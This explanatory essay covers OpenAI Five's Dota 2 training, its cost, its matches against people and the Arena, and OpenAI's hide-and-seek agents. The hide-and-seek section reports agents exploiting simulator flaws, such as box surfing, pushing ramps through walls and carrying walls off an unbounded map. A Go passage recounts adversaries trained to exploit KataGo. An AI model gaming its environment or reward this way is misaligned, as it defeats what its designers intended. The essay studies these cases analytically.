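A training cost estimate can leave out more spending than it includes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and costs, separated OpenAI's 2024 spending on cloud compute into the final training runs of released models and everything else, and found that most of that year's compute went to experiments.

### Surgery

OpenAI changed the game, the inputs or the network about every two weeks. Some changes were its own improvements, and others followed new releases of Dota 2, including one it adopted eight days before playing OG. Training a new agent from scratch each time would have taken too long, so OpenAI altered the trained network to play as well after the change as before, and then resumed training.

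The simplest case is widening a layer. Suppose one layer turns its input x into y = W₁x + B₁, and the next turns y into z = W₂y + B₂. OpenAI gave the added units random incoming weights and biases, written R and R′ here, and set their outgoing weights to zero:

$$\hat{W}_1=\begin{bmatrix}W_1\\R\end{bmatrix},\qquad \hat{B}_1=\begin{bmatrix}B_1\\R'\end{bmatrix},\qquad \hat{W}_2=\begin{bmatrix}W_2 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

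If the layer has two units with values 3 and 5 and outgoing weights 2 and 1, the next layer receives 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. A new unit with value 0.7 and outgoing weight 0 adds nothing, so the total is still 11 and the network plays exactly as before. Training can then move that weight away from zero if the new unit is useful. The incoming weights have to be random because identical new units would receive identical updates and remain copies of each other. New inputs also started with zero weights, so they had no effect on the network until training changed those weights.

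OpenAI could not always make the changed network match the old one exactly. In August 2018 it doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, increasing the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. Random weights in the new units would have disturbed the old ones, because an LSTM's state feeds back into it at the next timestep. If the new weights had all been zero, the new units would have stayed identical to each other. OpenAI therefore used small random weights, as large as possible without noticeably lowering TrueSkill.

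Changes to the available actions needed more care. A script originally controlled buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero at once. When OpenAI first gave the network control of buyback, the network used it worse than the script had. The rest of the network's strategy then began adapting to games in which both teams misused buyback. OpenAI solved this by introducing such changes in a small share of training games and raising the share gradually, slowing down if TrueSkill fell.

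Surgery was much worse at removing things than at adding them, so obsolete inputs stayed in the network, fixed at constant values. The 128 parameters that worked better when set to zero were one such leftover, from a short experiment in which team spirit varied at random between games. OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries on the agent that beat OG, and many other attempts failed.

### What Rerun cost

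Rerun began on 18 May 2019 and took two months to reach its win rate of over 98% against the final OpenAI Five. The paper's main text gives 12 June as the end date, but its appendix gives 12 July. The July date must be correct, because it fits the stated two months and the training schedule includes a change on day 42, which falls after 12 June.

Rerun improved fastest at the start, reaching a TrueSkill of 210 after 13 days and 258 after 42, compared with 254 for the version that beat OG. OpenAI stopped the run because it had confirmed that the final code could reproduce the original result. Berner and colleagues expected further improvement, since the rating was still rising and several settings had not reached their planned final values.

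If all the machines ran throughout the 55 days from 18 May to 12 July, the 1,024 GPUs used about 1.35 million GPU-hours, and the 51,200 CPUs, counted as one core each, used about 68 million core-hours. Interruptions would lower both numbers. Berner and colleagues report each machine group's share of the cost, but not the total or the prices OpenAI paid, so these hours can't be reliably converted into dollars.

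By day 42, Rerun had gone through 54,000 rounds of 32 updates, and each update used 983,040 timesteps of 0.133 seconds. That comes to roughly 7,000 years of Dota 2 seen from one team's side, compared with 45,000 years for OpenAI Five.

Repeating the result therefore took about a fifth of the compute the first run used. Much of the extra compute in the first run went into finding out what worked. OpenAI Five had spent months learning older versions of the game with a network that was still changing, and OpenAI had tested new settings during the run, some of which went badly. In the last days before The International, the annual Dota 2 championship, in August 2018, the team repeatedly changed the learning rate (the size of each update) in the hope of a sudden gain. The team later called this kind of frantic search "designing skyscrapers", after the shape of the resulting graph. Rerun followed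 a simple schedule based on what had worked.

But OpenAI could not have started with Rerun, because its code, inputs and schedule came out of the first run. Surgery was a reasonable choice while these were still changing. Berner and colleagues calculate that twenty fresh starts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of ten, although they admit that OpenAI would have made fewer changes in that case. Surgery may also have limited the original agent's skill, since it levelled off below Rerun's level. However, Rerun's 98% win rate comes from games against only one, closely related opponent.

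### Bigger batches and fresher data

Berner and colleagues also tested how efficiently the system used its machines and data. They ran these experiments at an eighth of Rerun's scale and for only about a week each, so the results apply to early training. Four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, but the team tested most of the other settings only once.

Increasing the batch size eightfold, to match Rerun's, let the experiment reach a TrueSkill of 175 in about 40% as many rounds of updates. It also took eight times as many machines, so reaching that rating used roughly 3.2 times as much compute. OpenAI used the extra compute to save time. Berner and colleagues estimate that with the smaller batch, Rerun would have taken at least five months instead of two. The speedup was greater at higher ratings, so large batches may have been less wasteful later in training,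 but the experiments stopped too early to tell.

Old data slowed learning considerably. In the first design, each machine finished a whole game before sending anything to the optimizers. By then the data could be hours old, and the network had been updated thousands of times since the game began. Updates based on it were often useless or harmful. Even in the improved system, deliberately delaying the data by about eight network versions, or a few minutes, slowed training significantly. OpenAI therefore aimed to use data no more than one version old.

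A run that waited for perfectly fresh data and used no sample more than once learned about as much per round of updates, but it took nearly three times as long to reach a TrueSkill of 150 because machines stood idle.

Reusing data also slowed training, which took about twice as long when the optimizers used each sample two or three times on average. With an average of 6.3 uses, the agent seemed to get stuck at a TrueSkill below 75, worse than the simple scripted opponent. This is surprising, because PPO's clipping is meant to make several updates on the same data safe. Part of the effect may have come from less varied data, since Berner and colleagues increased reuse by running fewer games at once.

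These results help explain why OpenAI spent so much on playing games. Running the games and choosing the actions together made up about 60% of the cost, so halving the number of machines used for both would have cut the daily bill by about 30%. If training then took twice as long, the total cost would have risen by about 40%.

### Compared with other training runs

AlphaStar, which Google's DeepMind trained to play StarCraft II at about the same time, used 384 TPU v3 chips for 44 days. The Register (2019) estimated that the chips alone would have cost an outside customer $3,244,032 at Google's public rate of $8 an hour. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* warns that a company's internal costs can differ widely from rental prices. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, AlphaStar used about 2 × 10^23 operations, or about three times OpenAI Five's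 6.7 × 10^22. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure excludes the GPUs used to choose actions.

Some recent self-play systems have been far cheaper, including one for Stratego, a two-player board game in which each side's pieces are hidden from the other. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the system's cost at a few thousand dollars. Earlier attempts had cost millions and fallen short of the best human players. *Stratego, l’IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) gives a figure of under $8,000.

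The Stratego system Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15 games to 1, with 4 draws. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that training took 16 GPUs for a week, plus four GPUs for four days to train a second network that guesses the hidden pieces. That is 3,072 GPU-hours, and Rerun used about 440 times as many. DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego system, played about 34 times as many training games as Ataraxos.

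An even smaller run was enough for Generals.io, an online game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's general without seeing most of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained their agent on four GPUs for seven days, or 672 GPU-hours. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

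Some of these savings come from newer chips and fast simulators. A GPU-hour in 2026 does far more computation than one in 2019, so the number of operations fell by less than the ratios suggest. The games are also simpler than Dota 2 in important ways, and neither result involves a team.

But better training methods helped too. Straka and colleagues updated their network only on the quarter of samples with the largest advantages, positive or negative. The rest came mostly from positions in which the game was already decided, so the network would have learned little from them. This allowed twice as many rounds of training in 24 hours. For competition, they averaged the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds. After the early part of training, the averaged network was about 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version, and averaging took almost no extra computation. The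 guarantee for fictitious play doesn't apply here, because it concerns an average of the players' choices, not of their parameters.

The largest AI systems have become far more expensive to train. In Epoch AI's data on 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, the cost of the final training run roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million, more than 100 times the rental estimate for AlphaStar. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. That sum covers much more than one training run, but at that rate the company spends $3.2 million, the estimate for AlphaStar, in about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five was a very large project for 2019, but its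 compute would now be a minor expense for a leading AI company.

### Was scale the main thing?

OpenAI had expected Dota 2 to require new algorithms, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system sets goals for another. In April 2019 it concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". Its main evidence was the improvement between the version that lost both its games at The International in August 2018 and the version that beat OG, which won 99.9% of games against the earlier one. OpenAI attributed this improvement to eight times more training compute.

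The outside researcher Alex Irpan had already changed his view in the same direction after the first team results in 2018. He had expected such long games to need more than PPO, but saw standard algorithms succeed at large scale. He then changed his estimate of what drives AI progress from an even split between hardware and software to 60% hardware and 40% software.

After The International, OpenAI used eight times as much training compute, but it also doubled the size of the LSTM, improved the inputs and lengthened the time horizon. In a separate test, extending a skilled agent's horizon from three minutes to between six and twelve made it win more often. The eightfold figure implies that the losing version had used about 100 petaflop/s-days. Rerun used only 50% more than that and became far stronger than the agent that beat OG. Great scale was clearly necessary with these methods, since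 even Rerun used more than a thousand GPUs for two months. Yet much of the eightfold increase seems to have gone into finding a good setup, which counts against treating compute as the whole explanation.

Berner and colleagues hypothesized that their methods could solve any continuous game between two teams with opposed interests, as long as hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel. They had tested the methods on one game with 17 heroes.

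OpenAI's results on adding heroes were mixed. In early training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%, so OpenAI estimated that a Rerun with 80 heroes would need about 20% more time. But when it spent several weeks training an already strong agent with up to 25 heroes, the agent played the new ones at only about the 95th percentile of human players and was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI didn't establish why, but possible reasons included a network that was too small and the difficulty of learning a new hero when every opponent has already mastered the others. The second result seems more relevant to the cost of training an agent to play the full game, because it comes from a later stage of training.

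Later work on other games gives the hypothesis some support. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a study in which well-tuned policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, matched algorithms based on game theory in games with hidden information. Researchers had long assumed that the game-theory algorithms would do clearly better. The Generals.io agent is a closer test. It trained with PPO against only its latest version, with no reward except for winning or losing, so it managed without the past opponents and extra rewards that OpenAI Five had relied on. It did need the two generals placed close together at first, so that a beginner would sometimes win by accident. Ataraxos is weaker support for OpenAI's particular methods, because it also searches through possible moves during play.

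One objection to this kind of learning is that it needs far too much experience. Berner and colleagues call their own algorithms sample inefficient, and OpenAI acknowledged that so much practice can be impractical outside a simulation. OpenAI responded with the example of its robotic hand, which learned to turn a block entirely in simulation and then turned a real one. This approach works only where someone can build a good enough simulator. Newer training methods also leave most of the problem unsolved. Straka and colleagues' method of selecting samples reduces the computation needed to update the network, but their agent needed just as much play to reach a given level.

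A second objection is that people built in too much, such as the precise game data and the hand-written scripts. Learning from the screen would have taken thousands more GPUs, according to The Register. OpenAI replies that it wanted to study strategy, not vision. Irpan had no problem with the inputs either, but he thought they made the teamwork less surprising. OpenAI's defence is fair for planning, but for the general hypothesis it means that each new game requires expert work on its inputs as well as computing time.

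The expense also made the research hard to check. OpenAI itself couldn't afford to repeat full-sized runs with one part changed, and it set many details by habit or preliminary tests. Few outside groups could have afforded such runs either. Cheap systems such as the Generals.io agent make controlled comparisons much easier. To test sample selection, Straka and colleagues trained five copies of the agent at each of four settings, and they released their code and simulator. Their findings come from a two-player game, however, and may not hold for teams. The simulator supports two-against-two play, but they left training on it for future work.

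Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes Go positions that defeat strong programs trained by self-play, although relative newcomers to the game can handle them. More compute doesn't necessarily remove such weaknesses, because an agent may not learn to handle situations it never meets in training. Rerun's 98% win rate against OpenAI Five doesn't rule them out, since both agents learned from self-play under nearly the same conditions and could share the same weaknesses.

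## OpenAI Five against and alongside people

People are a better test for weaknesses of this kind, because they learned Dota 2 from each other rather than from OpenAI Five's training games. Berner and colleagues list 24 major games against human teams between June 2018 and April 2019. OpenAI Five won 19 of them, under rules that changed between events. In the table, "drafted" means the two sides took turns choosing heroes, and "mirror match" means both sides played the same five heroes.

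| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI and audience teams | 4–0 | Mirror matches, several couriers, no invisibility |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Several couriers; drafted, but the audience chose the agent's heroes in the loss |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Several couriers, drafted |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a Chinese all-star team | 0–2 | Fixed line-ups |
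| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Two fixed line-ups, one drafted |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | One fixed line-up, one drafted, two mirror matches |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Drafted |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Drafted |

The human team that played on 5 August ranked in the top 0.05% of players. According to OpenAI, the agent's predicted chance of winning was 95% after the first draft, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even. For the third game, the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up for the agent. Its predicted chance of winning started at 2.9% and rose to 17% at one point, but it lost after 36 minutes. GosuGamers' *Bots decimate humans in the OpenAI exhibition match* lists the restrictions that day as a pool of 18 heroes, a ban on the items Bottle and Divine Rapier, and a personal courier for every player. Team Secret, a professional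 team, won two of its three games four days later.

OpenAI Five lost at The International soon after several big changes. On 17 August OpenAI moved the agent to a new version of Dota 2. The next day it switched to a single courier per team and removed some inputs that Berner and colleagues call "cheating" observations, without explaining what they were. The first match was four days later. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes the games as free of the last major restriction, presumably the extra couriers, and says the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both. A third party had chosen the line-ups, so the agent couldn't gain an advantage in the draft. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* reports that both human teams trapped heroes in situations the agent didn't know how to escape. Stronger opposition was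 probably not the only reason for the defeats, though Team Secret had already beaten the agent under the easier rules.

All five losses lasted more than 35 minutes, and all seven wins up to that point took less than 32. The list gives the same length, 31:33, for three games, so a few of the figures may be copying errors. Still, the pattern fits the early agent's tendency to win quickly or lose. In October it beat Team Lithium twice in games of more than 48 minutes, using line-ups from The International, and it won every listed game after that. Ten of those twelve wins were in private games.

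The two public games were against OG. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, noted that OG was only 11th in one world ranking at the time, but he didn't think it mattered much, since more training would probably have closed any remaining gap to the top teams. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG followed a plan in which it played the invisible hero Riki in an unusual role and had another hero "cut" creeps, which means killing the enemy's creeps before they reach the fighting. The first game was close until OpenAI Five began to force group fights, which it kept winning, often with heroes who survived with very little health. The second game lasted 21 minutes.

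### Were the matches fair?

OpenAI Five acted only on every fourth frame, and one timestep late, so it needed at least 5 to 8 frames to respond to an event. This gave it a minimum reaction time of 167 to 267 milliseconds, or 217 on average. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for a person in a laboratory test, and note that people probably take longer during a game. Irpan thought the agent looked like a player with very good mechanics, not a superhuman one.

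In a Reddit question-and-answer session that OpenAI's nadipity opened during the Arena, the public trial that followed the OG match, an OpenAI developer said that the agent's advantage came less from raw speed than from never being surprised. A person almost always gets there first when both expect something, such as a bonus about to appear on the map. But when an enemy appears unexpectedly, the person needs a moment to understand what has happened, while the agent reacts with its usual delay.

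OpenAI Five also never had to move a camera or click on anything to know what its team could see. Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019) attributes the win over OG mostly to correct split-second decisions about which enemy to attack together, when to cast spells, and how long a hero could survive. Berner and colleagues don't believe the difference in inputs biases the comparison significantly, but this is an opinion, since they report no match with a longer delay or a camera-sized view.

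The agent's inputs were also incomplete. In the Reddit session, a player pointed out that the agent couldn't see where Shrapnel, a spell that damages an area, had landed. Heroes walked in, took damage and walked out again. An OpenAI developer agreed, and another recalled that for some time the agent couldn't attack the hero Gyrocopter's missile because OpenAI hadn't made the missile visible to it.

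The hero pool seems to deserve more weight than either of these. Seventeen heroes allow 6,188 different teams of five, and the full 117 allow 167,549,733. Commenters in a Reddit discussion started by the writer gwern complained that the small pool lacked the mobile heroes people normally use against a team that groups up and attacks, because such heroes can slip past the group and destroy undefended buildings. They also complained that professionals had no reason to practise a 17-hero game that no tournament uses. Both sides had the same heroes to choose from, but OpenAI Five had trained only on this version of Dota 2 and close variants of it, while OG had prepared for a different one.

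After the match, the commentator Purge asked OG's N0tail how a longer series would go. N0tail was sure OG would win at least one of five games, and thought that over 50 games they would start winning "very very reliably". He also believed the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, meaning which parts of the map each side can see.

### The Arena

That same week, OpenAI tested something close to N0tail's prediction by letting anyone play against OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April 2019. The agent played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games.

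Berner and colleagues mention in a footnote that people abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI Five won, some of them right after the draft. Excluding those games leaves 4,075 wins in 4,117 games, or 99.0%. This is a little harsh on OpenAI Five, since people often quit because they were losing. It also raises people's win rate from about one game in 173 to one in 98. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* pairs the 4,075 wins, which exclude abandoned games, with the 99.4% rate, which includes them.

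The first human victory came after 459 games, a little over six hours in, when Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won a 45-minute game. GamesBeat reports that 115 people were on winning teams and that their average matchmaking rating, Dota 2's measure of skill, was 6,500. OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile, so most of these players were very strong. Teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, which implies that they played roughly 175 games in total.

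One team won ten games, and ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that it won them in a row. Luck can't explain this, because even at the winning teams' 24% win rate, the chance of winning any given ten games is less than one in a million. A team needs to win about 93% of its games to have an even chance of winning ten in a row.

ONE Esports also describes how the team did it. The players avoided group fights and split up to attack buildings in separate lanes. They intercepted enemy creeps so that none reached their own base. Dota 2 protects buildings from most damage while no enemy creeps are near, so OpenAI Five's heroes could do very little damage to a tower even when they stood in front of it. The team used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and leave again. It also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once OpenAI Five's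 ancient was exposed, the team destroyed it quickly because the agent was slow to defend.

OG had tried invisibility and creep cutting a few days earlier and lost, so knowing the tactics wasn't enough. The Arena team could keep playing until it executed them well. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that everyone faced the same version of the agent, with learning switched off, so a plan that worked once could work again.

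Self-play could have left this gap because OpenAI Five and its training opponents were all extremely good at group fights, so it would seldom have met a team that refused to fight. Some of the weakness came instead from the parts of its play that people had scripted. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called these a clear weakness that more training wouldn't fix, but he thought the agent could learn to deal with invisibility. The developers on Reddit were also puzzled by its use of wards. It sometimes dropped several on the same spot, perhaps to free space for better items, and one developer thought it had placed them much better the previous August. Wards, invisibility and N0tail's complaint all concern vision, which suggests a real weakness there and not a few unlucky games.

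### What a high win rate leaves open

Brockman concluded from the Arena that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. The results support this, because a simple trick would have spread among thousands of players comparing notes, and far more than 29 teams would have won.

Exploitability measures how an agent does against the strategy that works best against it, whereas a win rate is an average over whichever opponents turn up. Suppose one team in 200 knows a plan that always wins and all the others always lose. If every team plays equally often, the agent wins 99.5% of its games even though one plan always beats it. The Arena's ten-win team somewhat resembles this case, though ten games are too few to tell how reliable its plan was. Players also had little time to search for such plans, since the Arena was open for a little over three days and the average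 player spent two and a half hours in it.

A program can play far better than any person and still lose to a weaker opponent trained to beat it. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in Go by training an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, a superhuman program that learned by self-play. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. Researchers later tried three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, training it against a series of new adversaries, and using a different kind of network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Berner and colleagues report no comparable search for opponents that could exploit OpenAI Five.

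### Would it have worked with more heroes?

The results of OpenAI's two tests with larger hero pools seem to conflict. A pool of 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20%, but a strong agent training with a pool of 25 did not reach professional level with those heroes in time for the OG match.

Much of the difference comes from what OpenAI measured. To compare the runs fairly, it scored all of them in games using only the five heroes in the smallest pool. The 80-hero result therefore shows how much the extra heroes slowed learning of those five, and gives almost no information about how well the agent played the other 75. It also covers only early training, up to a TrueSkill of about 175, when most of what an agent has to learn (collecting gold, not dying, attacking towers) is useful for any hero. The 25-hero test measured how well the agent played the new heroes themselves, at a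 skill level where the details of their spells matter.

According to the Reddit session, OpenAI had picked the original heroes because they looked easy to learn, with simple abilities and ranged attacks. The first two additions, Drow Ranger and Huskar, came close to the level of the originals. OpenAI then added Pugna, Pudge, Venomancer, Mirana and Windranger to see whether the agent could learn new mechanics, but the expanded set never became competitive.

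Each hero also gets less practice as the pool grows. When OpenAI draws five heroes at random for each team, a given hero is on a given team in 29% of games with a pool of 17, and in 6% with a pool of 80. Total training would stay low only if skill with one hero carried over to others. The developers thought it did, because most new heroes quickly reached a rating between 3,000 and 5,000, but they said they hadn't fully validated the idea. They also found progress hard to measure because they lacked good reference opponents who played the new heroes. The estimate that a full-strength agent with 80 heroes would need only about 20% more training therefore rests on the weakest part of the evidence. The 25-hero test doesn't refute the estimate, since the heroes were still improving when OpenAI ran out of time.

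### People and bots on the same team

At the OG event OpenAI also showed a game in which each team had two people and three heroes controlled by OpenAI Five. In training, its teammates had always been copies of itself. OpenAI had assumed that playing alongside people would need dedicated training, and was very surprised by how well it worked (OpenAI, 2019). One advantage was that the network got the same kind of information about a human teammate as about a copy, even though the two behave differently.

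OpenAI's testers said that they felt supported, learned from the bots and had fun. The commentator Sheever recalled that a bot playing the hero Viper had given its life for her. She said it seemed to trust that she knew what she was doing, and "obviously I didn't". She meant this as praise, but it describes a failure of coordination. The bot plausibly acted as if its teammate would follow up the way a copy of itself would, and died when she didn't. Gwern, who watched the same exhibition, found it dull and the human play embarrassing.

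The cooperative mode was popular. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports 35,466 cooperative games in the Arena, almost five times the number of competitive ones, and WIN.gg counts 18,689 players in them. These figures don't show how well the teams worked. While the Arena was running, OpenAI's developers said they hadn't fully researched how the agent behaved in this mode and hoped the games would provide data. The Arena results that Berner and colleagues later published cover only the competitive games.

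OpenAI didn't report how often these mixed teams beat a team of five people or a team of five bots, or how much the agent's play suffered when a person replaced one of the bots. It also didn't compare the bots with human teammates of similar skill, which would be needed to support a claim about good teamwork. Other researchers have since run controlled studies of this kind in smaller games such as Overcooked and Hanabi. For Dota 2, there is good evidence that people enjoyed playing with OpenAI Five, but very little about how well it cooperated with them.

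## How tool use and division of labour emerged in hide-and-seek

Hide-and-seek is a far simpler game than Dota 2, so it is easier to see what the agents learned and how much that depended on their teammates. Baker and colleagues published their results five months after the match against OG. They used the same training system and algorithm as OpenAI Five, but scripted none of the play and gave no rewards for useful intermediate steps.

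### The game

The game takes place in a square arena inside MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share the arena with three to nine boxes, some of them elongated, and up to two ramps. The layout, including the immovable walls and rooms, changes from game to game. Agents are round and can move in any direction and turn. They can also grab and drag the nearest object in front of them, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

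Each game lasts 240 timesteps. The first 40%, or 96 timesteps, are a preparation phase in which the seekers can't move and nobody gets any reward. In each of the remaining 144 timesteps, every hider gets +1 if the whole team is hidden and −1 if any hider is seen, and every seeker gets the opposite. A hider whose team stays hidden throughout earns 144 points, while one whose team is seen for 44 of those timesteps earns 56.

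The agents also lose points for going too far outside the arena. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected AI behaviour, traces this penalty to early versions in which the ground went on forever. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. OpenAI then put walls around the arena and added the penalty, presumably in case the agents found a way out.

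### What each agent could see

Each agent receives the position and speed of every object and every other agent in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. Thirty range sensors, spaced evenly around its body, measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and an LSTM gives it a memory of its own. Hiders don't share what they see, so a hider can tell whether its teammate has closed a doorway only by looking. In Dota 2, all five heroes see whatever any one of them sees. Hide-and-seek therefore has less cooperation built in than OpenAI Five did, although the hiders on a team still share one set of parameters.

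The number of boxes and players varies, so the network uses attention, a technique also used in language models, to handle lists of different lengths. A small network first turns the data on each object into a vector. The attention layer then calculates, for each pair of objects, how much one should influence the other, and updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the rest. A box's vector can then reflect that a ramp is next to it. Objects that the agent can't see have no influence. Finally, the network pools all the vectors into one of fixed length and passes it to the LSTM. The order of the objects in the list makes no difference.

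The value function normally receives information about the whole arena. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agent itself could see, training never got past the third of the six stages described below. A likely reason is that hiders often benefit from things their teammates do out of view. If one hider locks the last free ramp while another is building a shelter on the far side of a wall, a value function with only the builder's view can't account for the ramp, so the points that follow appear to result from whatever the builder did last.

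### Six stages

Rewards are a poor measure of progress in a game like this, because one team's gain is the other's loss and the average can stay the same while both teams improve. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps, and how many they locked. The numbers of games are approximate, and the last one comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019).

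| Stage | Team that adapts | New behaviour | Total games played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Running away and chasing | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders | Building shelters from boxes and walls | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | Climbing into shelters with ramps | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | Moving ramps to the edge and locking them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | Riding on boxes ("box surfing") | 380 million |
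| 6 | Hiders | Locking all the boxes before building | 458 million |

Once the seekers can chase, a hider in the open is soon seen and loses a point per timestep. A box that happens to block the view for ten timesteps turns ten points lost into ten gained. Even half-built shelters therefore earn some reward, and training can improve on them gradually. The hiders end up pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them during the preparation phase.

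Chasing doesn't work against a locked shelter, so the seekers now lose a point in almost every timestep. If one of them gets over the wall by chance, the game therefore goes far better than the value function predicted, and training strongly reinforces what that seeker did. But to do this, the seeker has to drag a ramp to the shelter, place it against the side, climb it and drop in. The earlier steps earn nothing unless the last one succeeds, which probably explains why this stage took another 75 million games.

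The hiders needed only 10 million more episodes to respond to the seekers' use of ramps. They already knew how to drag and lock objects, so they only had to learn to take the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase and lock them there.

The researchers thought no new strategies would emerge once the ramps were locked, because the seekers had apparently lost their only tool. But the seekers could still climb a locked ramp where it stood. The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, and about 270 million games later, the seekers were bringing a box to the locked ramp, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it to the shelter. Bowen Baker, who led the project, told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected this.

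Box surfing works because the simulation's movement action applies an outside force to the agent, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Grabbing a box binds it to the agent, so an agent that stands on a box, grabs it and moves takes the box along. In reality, someone standing on a box can't move it across the floor by holding on and pulling, because the box pulls back equally hard and the two forces cancel out. They would need to push against the ground or a wall.

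The hiders responded by locking every box, including those they weren't using, before building the shelter. Seekers could still reach the locked ramps but had no movable box to ride.

The strategies build on one another rather than cycling as they would in rock-paper-scissors. In the last stage the hiders still build shelters and lock the ramps, and they have added one more precaution. Because each new response leaves the older defences in place, hiders that forgot them would do worse, which may partly explain why plain self-play worked so well here.

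### Exploiting the physics

Box surfing was one of several tricks that depended on the simulator. Some hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the arena at the right angle, which forced them through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach. Packt Hub lists another trick from OpenAI's announcement, in which a seeker used a ramp at a wall to launch itself upward.

Dharna and colleagues treat all this as a case of agents exploiting weaknesses in their environment, and point out that the designers had wanted strategies a person might try. But it's hard to separate exploits from intended strategies. Locking a ramp at the edge of the arena and pushing it out through the wall serve the same purpose and are rewarded in the same way. The agents had no information about which features of the simulation its designers intended. The difference matters to anyone who hopes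 to use such agents in the real world, where they could still use ramps but couldn't box surf.

### Evidence of teamwork

Baker and colleagues observed that hiders often fetched separate boxes when building a shelter. Once ramps became a threat, the preparation phase was often too short for every hider to deal with them. The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019) describes one hider preparing the shelter while the other took care of the ramps.

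The hiders can divide work like this without the identifying input that OpenAI Five's heroes needed, because they start in different places and see different things. One may be next to a ramp and another next to a box.

The main evidence of teamwork is that teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. This evidence is limited, because two hiders who ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. On average, each hider locked about 63% as many boxes as a lone hider in teams of two, and 45% as many in teams of three. The count alone doesn't show whether teammates share the work efficiently, since a shelter needs only so many boxes, or get in each other's way.

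Two variants of the game give better evidence. In a simpler version with a room in one quarter of the arena, hiders learned to pass boxes to each other. Giving up a box helps only if a teammate uses it, so this is hard to explain as each hider doing what it would have done alone.

In another variant, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers and learned to work together to trap them. The preparation phase must have made this much easier, since the seekers can't move during it. A small change in the goal led the agents to use similar objects to shut opponents in instead of keeping them out, which shows that this kind of training could produce more than shelter building. OpenAI included the food and one-room versions in the code it released.

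This evidence comes mostly from watching teams play. A more direct test of whether hiders learned to respond to their teammates would replace one hider with an agent from a different training run and measure how much the team's score fell. If they had learned this, the remaining hiders should adjust when the new partner starts with the ramp instead of the boxes.

### What competition, teams and varied layouts contribute

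Baker and colleagues also changed the variety of the training games and the size of the teams, and counted how many stages appeared. Four of these comparisons are the most useful for judging the role of teamwork:

| Players per team | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|
| One to three | Random | 6 |
| One | Random | 6 |
| Larger teams | None | 4 |
| One | None | 2 |

The second row shows that tool use didn't depend on cooperation. One hider and one seeker went through all six stages, including box surfing. Competition could produce this sequence without teammates, and any division of labour that larger teams learned was in addition to it.

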